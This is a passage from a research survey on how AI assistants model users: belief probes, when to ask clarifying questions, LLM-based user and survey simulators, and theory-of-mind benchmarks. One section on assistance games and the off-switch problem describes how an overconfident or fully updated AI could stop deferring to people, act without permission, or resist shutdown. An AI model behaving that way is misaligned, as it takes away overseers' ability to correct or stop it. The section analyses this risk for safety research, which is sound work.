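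| Model | With a belief pattern from itself | With one from the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on guesses | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Trained on right answers | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Better beliefs improved the second model, but not to the level of the first, so the two differ both in what they represent and in how they use it. In a further test that supports this, the researchers used the exact assistant's rule to choose flights based on the preferences the probes had read from each model. Agreement with the assistant rose only from 0.84 to 0.86 for the model trained on guesses. It rose from 0.69 to 0.78 for the other model, which evidently held information it was not using.

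The evidence that the model acts on its beliefs is partial. Changing the activity in a single layer, or over only a few words, had little effect. The intervention worked less well on Llama 3.1 8B than on Gemma, and hardly at all on Qwen 2.5 7B. A pattern recorded from users who like short flights might also include a tendency to pick short flights, which would change recommendations in the same way without being a belief about the user.

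The trained models also gave their chosen flights higher probabilities than the exact assistant did. The average was 0.74 for the model trained on guesses, 0.72 for the model trained on right answers, and 0.46 for the exact assistant. This gap does not show overconfidence, because the 0.46 comes from setting the assistant's $\beta$ to 1 and is not the chance that the user will choose the flight. It is fairer to compare each model's probability with its accuracy. In the earlier experiment, the model trained on guesses was right 76% of the time after five rounds, and the model trained on right answers was right 61% of the time. These figures suggest that the first model is roughly calibrated on average and the second is overconfident, but only weakly, because the two experiments used different test cases.

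### When a question is worth its cost

The assistant in the flight task can only watch, but a real assistant can also ask. Suppose a user wants either the cheap flight or the fast one, and the evidence supports a probability of 0.6 for the cheap one. Booking the right flight is worth 1, booking the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and annoyance. Booking the cheap flight at once yields 0.6 on average, while asking first yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

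The general rule compares the best action after each possible answer $y$ with the best action now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the net value of a question $q$ as:

$$\sum_y P(y \mid q)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid y] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] \;-\; c$$

Here $U(a)$ is the usefulness of action $a$ and $c$ is the penalty for asking the question. In the example, the net value of asking is 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the assistant should ask. A question whose answer could not change the booking has a net value of −0.1, even if it would reveal a lot about the user.

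The best choice also depends on how reliable the answer is, how bad a mistake would be, and whether the user can correct it:

| Situation | Book the cheap flight at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| The user's answer is right only 80% of the time | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| A wrong booking loses 5 | −1.40 | 0.90 |
| The user can correct a wrong booking at a cost of 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

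Now suppose the assistant wrongly believes there is a 0.95 probability that the user wants the cheap flight. It expects 0.95 from booking and 0.90 from asking, so it books. Booking yields 0.6 on average, 0.3 less than asking would, and the assistant never asks the question that would have exposed its overconfidence. Higher stakes give some protection. If a wrong booking loses 5, the assistant expects only 0.70 from booking without asking, so it asks.

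In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated users, a traveller asked for a flight from New York to Los Angeles. In its first reply, before the traveller had stated any preference, GPT-5.5 recorded a $280 Southwest flight as the cheapest plausible option. The traveller wanted American Airlines and lounge access, but the system did not allow changes to a recorded choice, so GPT-5.5 scored zero. In the standard version of the same conversation, 18 of the 19 main models recorded the right flight. Only a few models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, habitually committed too early.

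### Experiments on clarifying questions

Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the quantities in the formula. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, predicts the answer to each possible question, and asks only if the best question has a positive net value. One task was a version of the flight task with eight features, in which the assistant could question the user. In most settings, the method matched or beat rules that stop asking after a fixed number of questions or at a fixed level of confidence, even when the researchers had tuned those rules for the task.

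The method did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. In a guessing game about animals and diseases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best tuned rule. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. An assistant with accurate probabilities should not lose on average by asking, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The loss therefore suggests that the model overestimated the value of the answers. A check of its probabilities is consistent with this, since both models were reasonably calibrated about animals but less so about diseases.

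*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to requests in ordinary language. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model write several guesses about what the user means and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's reply to a question and compares the result of asking with that of acting now. In simulated cooking tasks, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR's prompt included examples of other users' preferences, and without them it satisfied about 50%. That was roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but REVOIR used one eleventh of the questions.

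More reasoning did not have the same effect. On ambiguous factual questions, GPT-5.4-mini with an ordinary reasoning prompt rarely asked for clarification above the lowest reasoning effort levels, and its answers improved little. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it has understood the question.

They also tested what happens when users can correct a wrong answer, as in the last row of the table above. With Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR was the only method that then needed fewer questions and corrections in total. The users in these experiments were language models, and real people may give vaguer answers or lose patience. How much a question burdens the user is also hard to determine in advance. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent with several tasks for the same person, where a question about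 one task uses attention that another task may need more.

### Deference and the off switch

The same reasoning underlies a proposal for keeping AI systems under human control. In an assistance game, a person and an AI both work towards the person's goal, but only the person knows it. The AI treats the person's actions as evidence about the goal. The person can also choose actions to teach the AI, because the best action depends partly on what the AI currently believes, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains.

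*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies this to shutdown. A robot can carry out a plan at once, drop it, or propose it to a person who can switch the robot off. Suppose an assistant is considering a non-refundable ticket that is worth 10 if the user wants it and −10 if not. Dropping the plan is worth 0. The other two options are worth:

| Assistant's probability that the user wants it | Buy at once | Let the user decide | Let a user decide who errs 10% of the time |
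|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the user never errs, letting the user decide is never worse than buying without permission, because the user blocks only bad purchases. This advantage shrinks as the assistant becomes surer of what the user wants. If the user errs 10% of the time, the assistant expects to do better by buying without permission once it puts the probability that the purchase is good above 0.9. Overconfidence therefore removes the assistant's reason to defer as well as its reason to ask. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the opposite risk, that a robot with too much doubt will defer so often that it is of little use.

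The standard objection is that this reason to defer is temporary. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference, and Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. An uncertain AI accepts shutdown because the person knows something it does not. But it could learn that information by watching people, and then act on it. Once it has learned all it can, it learns nothing new from a shutdown command. If its way of learning was flawed, it will by then be confidently pursuing the wrong goal. An AI that expects to reach that point may resist shutdown earlier so that it can finish learning.

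The traveller who wanted American Airlines shows how the learning could go wrong. An assistant that considers only price, duration, stops and departure time can't learn that the traveller prefers American. It would explain the traveller's choices by some mixture of those four factors, and after enough bookings it might be confident enough to stop asking. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs formal cases of this kind, in which errors in the AI's model of possible goals remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

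Defenders of the approach reply that the fault lies in the list of goals or the prior, not in being uncertain. If the true goal is on the list and the AI learns it correctly, the AI will still do what people want after it stops deferring. That is true, but people want an off switch mainly in case the designers made a mistake they didn't notice. Uncertainty about goals gives an AI a reason to defer while it can still learn from people, but it protects against gaps in the AI's knowledge better than against errors in its assumptions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot must represent its uncertainty about their goals to stay under supervision. That makes uncertainty necessary but doesn't show that it is enough.

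Deference can also fail when the AI knows something the person does not. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the person can judge the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that letting the person and the AI exchange a limited amount of information could make the AI defer less, even though it never made the expected result worse for either of them. Carey proposes looking for systems whose obedience to shutdown commands rests on weaker assumptions than having the whole prior right, for example that one small, verified part of the program works correctly.

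## Using a language model to stand in for people

The users who answered REVOIR's clarifying questions in the previous section were themselves language models, as are the users in many tests of AI assistants. Researchers call such a stand-in a user simulator. They also use language models in place of survey respondents and volunteers in experiments, because simulated answers are much cheaper than real ones. The usual procedure has four steps:

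1. Choose a population, such as the adults of one country or the customers of a shop.
2. Give the model a profile of each simulated person, such as their age and job, their past answers or an interview with them.
3. Have the model answer as each person, and add up the answers.
4. Put the same questions to real people and compare.

A shorter version skips the profiles and asks the model what percentage of the population would choose each answer.

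A model has default answers before it gets a profile. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured these defaults for eleven models on four subjects, including party preference and immigration. Between 13% and 83% of a model's answers would have had to change to match the real spread of answers. Profiles reduced the mismatch. Simulating more people also helped until the benefit levelled off at 50 to 100 people, because a larger sample removes random error but not the model's bias.

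### Averages, effects and spreads

Suppose a city asks 100 people and 100 simulated people to rate a planned bus line from 1 to 5, first at a low fare and then at a higher one.

| | Rate it 1 | Rate it 2 | Rate it 3 | Rate it 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, low fare | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 3.0 |
| Simulated, low fare | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 3.0 |
| People, higher fare | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 2.6 |
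| Simulated, higher fare | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 2.6 |

The simulation gets both averages right, as well as the 0.4 drop caused by the fare. But half the real people love the low-fare line and half have no use for it, while the simulated people are all lukewarm. A planner therefore couldn't use the simulation to estimate how many people will ride the bus.

In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave eleven language models the same instructions as the human participants in nine published experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, reproduced the statistical findings of seven experiments, but the spread of the models' answers often differed from people's.

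A language model can reproduce the direction of a human effect but get its size wrong. In one experiment, people forecast demand from past sales. The ideal forecaster ignores the latest error when demand is stable and corrects for 94% of it when demand is unstable. People corrected for 59% and 89%, so they overreacted in the first case and slightly underreacted in the second. GPT-4 corrected for 16% and 33%. This counts as a successful replication because GPT-4 also overreacted in the first case and underreacted in the second, but a firm that used it to simulate its staff would wrongly expect them to respond far too slowly to a real change in demand.

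None of the eleven models that Zhang and colleagues tested reproduced both findings of an experiment on queues. In the experiment, some customers know whether a product is good and the rest have to guess from the waiting time, so a short queue suggests a bad product and a long queue suggests a good one. GPT-4 treated a short queue as a bad sign but saw a long wait only as a drawback. DeepSeek-V3 treated a long queue as a good sign but still bought almost every time when the wait was short. All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model.

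A simulation can also match the overall distribution of answers while getting individuals' answers wrong. If it swapped the answers of equal numbers of people who love the bus line and people who don't, every total in the table would still match, but all of those people's answers would be wrong. When Wang and colleagues added detail to the profiles step by step, 26% of the steps improved either accuracy about individuals or the match with the population while worsening the other.

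### Simulated customers and real ones

The best comparisons of simulated and real users come from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an order. The agent looks up and changes records. It succeeds if the final database is correct and it has given the customer the required information.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, replaced the simulated customer with people from four countries. They first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, then chose 18 tasks, three at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. With people in the United States, the same agent's average was close to that, at 45.2%, but the average gap across the six levels of difficulty, which they report as a calibration error, was 15.1 percentage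 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably chance, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row. This effect can't explain the difference between groups of people. The calibration error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% compared with 50.6%). A developer who relied on the simulated customers would not have seen this disparity.

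Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran a larger comparison (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026), with 451 people, 31 simulators and all 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier for the agent than people did. With four models trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour, the agent succeeded less often than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to realism.

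This study also measured how much groups of people differ from one another by having three separate groups do every task. The calibration error between these groups was 8.1 points, while the error between the 16 simulators in the main results and people ranged from 9.6 to 22.0. GPT-4o had the lowest error, so its results were nearly as close to those of a group of people as another group's would be. But it behaved differently from people. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and to change approach quietly when the agent made a mistake, where a person might complain.

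Simulated customers also rated the agent more highly than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of overall performance were higher by 18% of the scale. The benchmark's automatic score could not replace human ratings either, since people considered 71% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing for *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how each user behaved, and software sorted the descriptions into 500 types. The researchers then measured how much the distribution of types differed between groups, with 0 meaning identical. Two sets of real users with similar coding goals differed by 0.03, while the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users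 by 0.25. It failed to reproduce terse, businesslike users and added enthusiastic ones who often said thank you. Drawing each conversation at random from Gemini or GPT-5.4 reduced the difference to 0.23.

### Building a simulated reader

Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, describe a simulator in enough detail to show what each part does. They wanted to measure how much readers learn from science news. Thirty undergraduates answered six questions on each of 30 topics, read a news article, a scientific abstract or a social-media post, and answered the questions again from memory. One option was always "I do not know". The researchers then built a simulated reader by adding one component at a time:

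| Simulated reader | Correct | Wrong | Don't know | Average error per question in the share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% | 61 points |
| + personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% | 60 points |
| + memory limit | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% | 53 points |
| + "don't know" option | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% | 40 points |
| + sampling from stated probabilities | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% | 33 points |
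| *People* | *35.2%* | *40.7%* | *24.1%* | |

The personas were five types of student based on the participants' answers, such as a "heavy abstainer" and an "overconfident misreader". Telling the model to answer as one of these students hardly changed its answers. Under the memory limit, the model had to write a short note on what it remembered from the text and then answer from the note alone. It gave fewer correct answers as a result but expressed no doubt.

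The "don't know" option had a large effect, but wrong answers stayed rare because the model now chose that option when it might have guessed. The last component fixed most of this by having the model state a probability for every option and the program draw one at random according to those probabilities. If a model gives the right answer a 60% probability and always picks the most probable option, all its simulated readers answer correctly, whereas with sampling 40% of them don't.

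After some further tuning, the finished simulator gave 39.1% correct answers and 30.4% "don't know". This match is not an independent test, because the researchers had tuned the simulator on the same students' answers. The version with all four added components was only three points off the students' overall share of correct answers, but it was off by 33 points on a typical question (last column of the table). The overall share was close because too many correct answers on some questions cancelled out too few on others.

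Soós and colleagues then used the simulator to choose training articles for a news-writing model, and tested the result on new readers. These readers learned 78% of what they had not known beforehand when they read the new model's articles, and 72% when they read those of the strongest automatic competitor. The simulator had predicted 38% and 33%. It correctly predicted which articles would teach readers more, and was nearly right about the difference, but both percentages were about half the true ones. It was also poor at predicting which topics would show the largest gains. The test compared two different writing systems, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the simulator.

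### Why simulated people differ from real ones

A language model cannot easily keep its own knowledge out of its answers when it stands in for a person. Even the finished reader, before it had read anything, had more knowledge than the students. This problem may be worse in larger models, since they have more knowledge. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2023 which found that larger models often gave unnaturally accurate answers when simulating people.

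Training a model to be a helpful assistant probably causes much of the politeness. In a preliminary experiment by Mehri and colleagues, a small Qwen model was closer to real users on writing tasks before this training than after it. Zhang and colleagues credit such training for their models' success in reproducing experimental effects, but they tested no models without it, so their results can't confirm that it helped. Both could be right if the training teaches a model typical human judgments but also makes it express them too uniformly.

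Personas can reduce the variety of a model's answers as well as add to it. Suppose 60% of young renters in a city support a rent cap. A model that gives the most likely answer for each profile will have every young renter support it. In one case from Wang and colleagues, extra profile details made a Qwen model more accurate about individuals' views on immigration. But the share of simulated people who called immigration's effect "quite good" rose from 35% to 44%, further from the real share of 31%.

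Telling a language model to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the calibration error for some groups by telling simulated customers to be less polite. But when Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on all the differences they had found, the calibration error of GPT-5 mini rose from 18 to 29 points on 50 tasks.

The choice of model can matter more than the prompt. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models how likely various travellers were to fly to each of 300 airports. When they repeated the question, each model's top destinations soon stopped changing, but Llama models of different sizes gave the same top five in fewer than 13% of cases. A developer who sees stable answers from one model could easily mistake them for evidence of where travellers would fly.

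### Training on human choices

Another approach is to train the model on what people do. The best-known example is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the models psychologists had built for each task.

Centaur's creators presented it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, replies that it leads away from such a theory, towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise accepts that Centaur predicts well but objects to treating this as evidence that it works like a mind.

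The objection matters most when Centaur is used as a stand-in for people in situations unlike any it was trained on, because mechanisms that fit the same 160 experiments may predict different things there.

### Agents built from interviews

A developer can also give the model much more information about each person. Park, Zou and colleagues simulated 1,052 Americans in *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for two hours, and the transcript, about 6,500 words, went into the model's prompt. Each participant separately answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, and their simulated version then answered the same questions.

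People do not always repeat their own answers, so the researchers asked them the same questions again two weeks later and scored the simulations relative to that consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the simulation matches 66%, it scores 66/80, or about 83%. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, which first appeared in 2024, reports in its revised abstract that simulations based on interviews averaged 83%. The average was 82% with survey answers, 86% with both, and 74% with only demographic facts such as age and sex. Two hours of interview therefore added nine points over demographic facts alone, and including survey answers as well added three more.

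The interviews also made accuracy more equal across racial and ideological groups. Joon Sung Park told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that an interview includes a person's idiosyncrasies, so the model relies less on generalisations about race. The results were weaker outside surveys. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a score of 66% for economic games, in which people divide or risk money.

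Twin-2K-500, which collected more than 500 answers from each participant, shows a similar limit. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), its simulated people matched participants' answers 88% as well as participants matched their own earlier answers, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. Companies such as Outset and Listen Labs already sell simulations based on interviews. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) notes that little is known about how well these simulations predict reactions to new advertisements and similar material.

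### Combining a few real answers with many simulated ones

If a simulation is biased, a small number of real answers can reveal by how much. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) describes the main method, prediction-powered inference. The model predicts answers for a large group of $N$ people and for a small group of $n$ people who also answer for themselves. With $f$ for a predicted answer and $y$ for a real one, the estimate is:

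$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{large group}} f \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{small group}} (y - f)$$

Suppose a model predicts that 60% of 10,000 people support a plan. In a random sample of 100 other people, it predicts 62% support, but only 52% say yes. The prediction for the sample is 10 points too high, so subtracting 10 points from the original 60% gives a corrected estimate of 50%.

The correction removes the bias on average, but the precision it adds depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals. If the model is wrong about 20 of the 100 people, the standard error is about 4.4 points, compared with 5.0 from the 100 real answers alone. Interviewing about 30 more people would give the same improvement. If the model is wrong about 40, the standard error is 6.3 points, which is worse than using the real answers alone. An extension called PPI++ avoids this loss of precision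 by giving a poor model less weight.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures a simulator by the number of real people it can replace. Let $V$ be the variance of one random person's answer and $G$ the simulator's average squared error, both summed over the possible answers. The simulator is worth $r = V/G$ respondents. On a question where people split 60 to 40, $V$ is 0.48. A simulator that predicts 70 to 30 has a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If that is also its average squared error, it is worth 24 people.

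A pollster can then count the simulator's prediction as 24 extra respondents. If 57% of 100 real people say yes and the simulator predicts 70%, the combined estimate is (100 × 57 + 24 × 70)/124, or 59.5%. Unlike the previous method, this needs no predictions about individuals, but the pollster has to estimate from similar past questions how many respondents the simulator's prediction should count for.

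Bang and colleagues tested 16 models on 961 questions from older surveys. The models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra. On 250 questions from polls taken in October and November 2026, after the models' training, the range was 7 to 49. The figures were probably higher because most of the new polls took place in the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better. On surveys of Africa and Latin America, even the best model was worth fewer than 20 respondents.

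Using more models hardly helped. All 16 together were worth only 25 respondents on the older surveys, because they made mostly the same mistakes. They would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated. Real survey results helped much more. On weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents by itself, 38.5 when its prompt included the real results of three other questions from the same survey, and 50.5 when it included the results of half the survey. When it estimated the views of a subgroup, such as one party's voters, it was worth 27 people from that group without the result for the whole population and 163 with it.

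Simulating respondents added little when a recent poll had already asked the same question. Poll results a few weeks old were as informative as a survey of 286 people, and averaging them with a simulator's prediction improved on them by at most 1%.

These figures are averages over many questions, but the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. Asking a second model does not reveal which questions those are, because when the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

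## Predicting what one particular person believes or will do

A simulator that reproduces a poll may still be no use for predicting what Anna will answer. Suppose 60% of a website's users like a comment. A model that gives every user a 60% chance of liking it is calibrated, but it can't tell any two users apart. Suppose also that half of the users like such comments 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. A model that recognises which half a user belongs to is calibrated too, and it has a much better Brier score. The last column gives the score after a tester shuffles the forecasts among the users:

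| Forecast | Brier score | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for everyone | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% or 30%, depending on the user | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Shuffling doesn't affect the first model, because its forecasts contain nothing about the individual, but it removes the second model's advantage, which came from matching forecasts to people.

### How much of the accuracy concerns the person

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, applied this idea to four public datasets of human answers and language models' predictions of those answers. They split each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from it. If people rate a film 80 on average and Anna rates it 60, her deviation is −20. A model that predicts 80 for everyone will have small errors for most people without containing any information about Anna.

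The language models' predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variance in these deviations. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model, by 1 to 3 points out of 100. That baseline had an advantage because it used other people's answers to the same question, which the language model had not seen. The models did use some personal information. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled GPT-4.1's predictions among the participants in one dataset, the variance explained fell from 4.4% to almost zero.

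People's inconsistency also limits what any model can predict. In Twin-2K-500, the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variance in their deviations was stable. The language model explained 5.3% of the variance, about an eleventh of the stable part. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, such as one person's dislike of one food, rather than a general tendency to give high or low answers. A general description of a person is little help in predicting such specifics, but it is more useful for predicting political views. The model recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variance on ten questions about support for policies, compared with 0.4 points on 29 other questions.

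Park and colleagues reported a score of 83% for simulations based on interviews, but predicting common answers also raises that score, so it doesn't show how much the simulations captured about the individual. They scored nine points higher than simulations based on demographic facts, which is better evidence that they captured something about the individual.

People far from the average are the hardest to predict. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and three open models by giving them a person's social-media posts and having them fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions. The models did better on people with middling scores, and their predictions for people at the extremes were often too close to the middle. Average error can look low in such a test simply because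 most people are near the average.

### What theory-of-mind tests measure

In a false-belief test, the story determines what Sally believes, and the model only has to name the right place. It passes whether it gives the basket a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. If models always pass, 0.99 is the better calibrated answer. But a model that also assigns 99% to a guess about what Anna believes, when the evidence supports only 70%, is badly overconfident, and testing it on more stories like Sally's would not reveal this.

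The tests have become harder. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is where the cake actually is. In Hi-ToM, an older benchmark, only 2.5% of the questions with four layers of belief required a different story event to settle each layer.

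In HOPTOM, a new benchmark by You et al., every layer depends on a different event. These figures are the percentages of right answers for two 2026 models. The step-by-step results cover only the half of the stories written as prose.

| Model and prompt | One layer | Four layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 92 | 32.5 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Sol, step by step | 94 | 42 | 44 |
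| Claude Opus 5.5, direct answer | 69.5 | 16 | 21.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, step by step | 93 | 49 | 41 |

With extended reasoning, the four frontier models in the study averaged 60.5% on four-layer questions and 57.9% on five-layer ones. People got about 9% of these questions right, though they could not reread the story. When the models instead wrote down who had seen what and left the rest to a short program, their averages rose to 83.2% and 85.8%. The benchmark leaves out degrees of belief, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can tell how sure someone is.

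*CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 models on false-belief stories, where they averaged 77% accuracy, compared with 98% for people. It measured confidence on separate questions that were not about other minds. On those, the models were right 66% of the time with an average confidence of 86%, while people were right 72% of the time with an average confidence of 79%.

### A model of the other person or a shortcut?

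A model can identify a person's belief without using it to predict what they will do. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B identified a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50%, so the model was probably making a systematic error, perhaps predicting that the character would act on facts only the reader knew. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised the score to 63.2%. The study tested three small models, and the gap varied a lot between them.

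Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked inside two older open models to see how they track outdated beliefs. In one story, Alice sees a food truck and drives away before its owner moves it. In a matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. A third version used computer code in which a copied list keeps its old value after the original changes. In the model they studied most closely, largely the same components detected that the belief, the photograph or the copy was out of date. Adding the "out of date" signal from the photograph stories to the belief stories changed the model's answers at least as much as adding the signal from the belief stories themselves.

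This is a real method for handling false beliefs, not memorisation of the Sally story. But it treats Alice's mind much like a fixed record, with no room for doubt, guesses or rumours. Sahin and colleagues did not test characters who revise their beliefs repeatedly, and they leave open the possibility that the models have other components specific to beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes earlier experiments in which probes could read both the true state of the world and a character's belief from a model's internal activity. The reading of the character's belief was less stable and changed with irrelevant details of the prompt.

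Teaching is a good test because a teacher has to act on a guess about what the learner doesn't know. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a learner moves down through a network of circles, collecting points. The learner knows only some of the connections and takes the best route it can find. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, then reveals one connection to the learner.

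In an example from the instructions, the learner visits circles worth 2, 1 and 1 points, although the second circle also leads to one worth 3. A learner who knew about that connection would have used it, so the teacher can infer that this learner doesn't know about it, which is inverse planning applied to knowledge. Revealing the connection raises the total from 4 to 6. However, a teacher who ignored the learner and picked the connection between the most valuable circles would have made the same choice.

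To tell such strategies apart, Harootonian and colleagues fitted several mathematical models of teaching to the choices of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other language models. A model that uses Bayes' rule to infer what the learner knows best fitted the choices of most of the language models. It also fitted better than the points rule on networks designed to make that rule fail. Human teachers were more divided, with some reasoning about the learner and others following simple rules.

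In a second experiment, however, the language models taught no better, and sometimes worse, when they first had to mark three connections that the learner probably didn't know. The connections they marked were sensible, and the same exercise improves human teaching. Harootonian and colleagues warn that a model could have learned to map routes and points directly to good advice, without representing what the learner knows. They suggest testing with learners who behave in unfamiliar ways. The results make a crude shortcut unlikely for most of these models but can't rule out a sophisticated one.

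### Estimating how sure someone else is

Sicilia and Alikhani (2025), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, tested directly whether language models can estimate another person's doubt. They define a person's false uncertainty as:

$$\text{false uncertainty} = P - p$$

Here $P$ is the probability the person gives to something and $p$ is its true probability. If Anna is 70% sure that the object is in box A and the true probability is 27%, her false uncertainty is 0.43. An ordinary false belief is the extreme case, where she is certain of something false.

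They used three collections of conversations. The last column gives the best result of any chat model at estimating how sure people were of their own satisfaction or liking:

| Dataset | Conversation | Rating | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaSiNo | Two people bargain over camping supplies | Satisfaction with the deal, 1–5 | 3.9% |
| CANDOR | Two strangers get to know each other by video | Liking for the partner, and guess at the partner's liking, 1–7 | 2.3% |
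| MultiWOZ | A user makes bookings with a person playing an automated assistant | The user's satisfaction as judged by crowd workers, 1–5 | 6.8% |

Seven chat models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, read each conversation and rated the person's certainty from 1 to 10. An eighth model, M2-BERT, converted the text into numbers for training separate predictors. The three tasks were to estimate a person's certainty about their own attitude, their certainty about their partner's attitude, and their false uncertainty. Only CANDOR had the ratings needed for the last two.

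The chat models' raw answers were far worse than predicting the average for everyone. After Sicilia and Alikhani fitted a straight-line correction to 100 conversations, the answers explained 1.5% of the variance on average. Platt scaling did not fix the problem. The headline result of 7% is GPT-4o's score on MultiWOZ. With eight times as much data for the correction, the best single result was 12.5%, but the average was only 2.1%.

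Even explaining 7% of the variance improves predictions only slightly. If people's true percentages are spread evenly from 0 to 100, predicting 50 for everyone gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 29 points. Explaining 7% of the variance reduces that error to 28 points.

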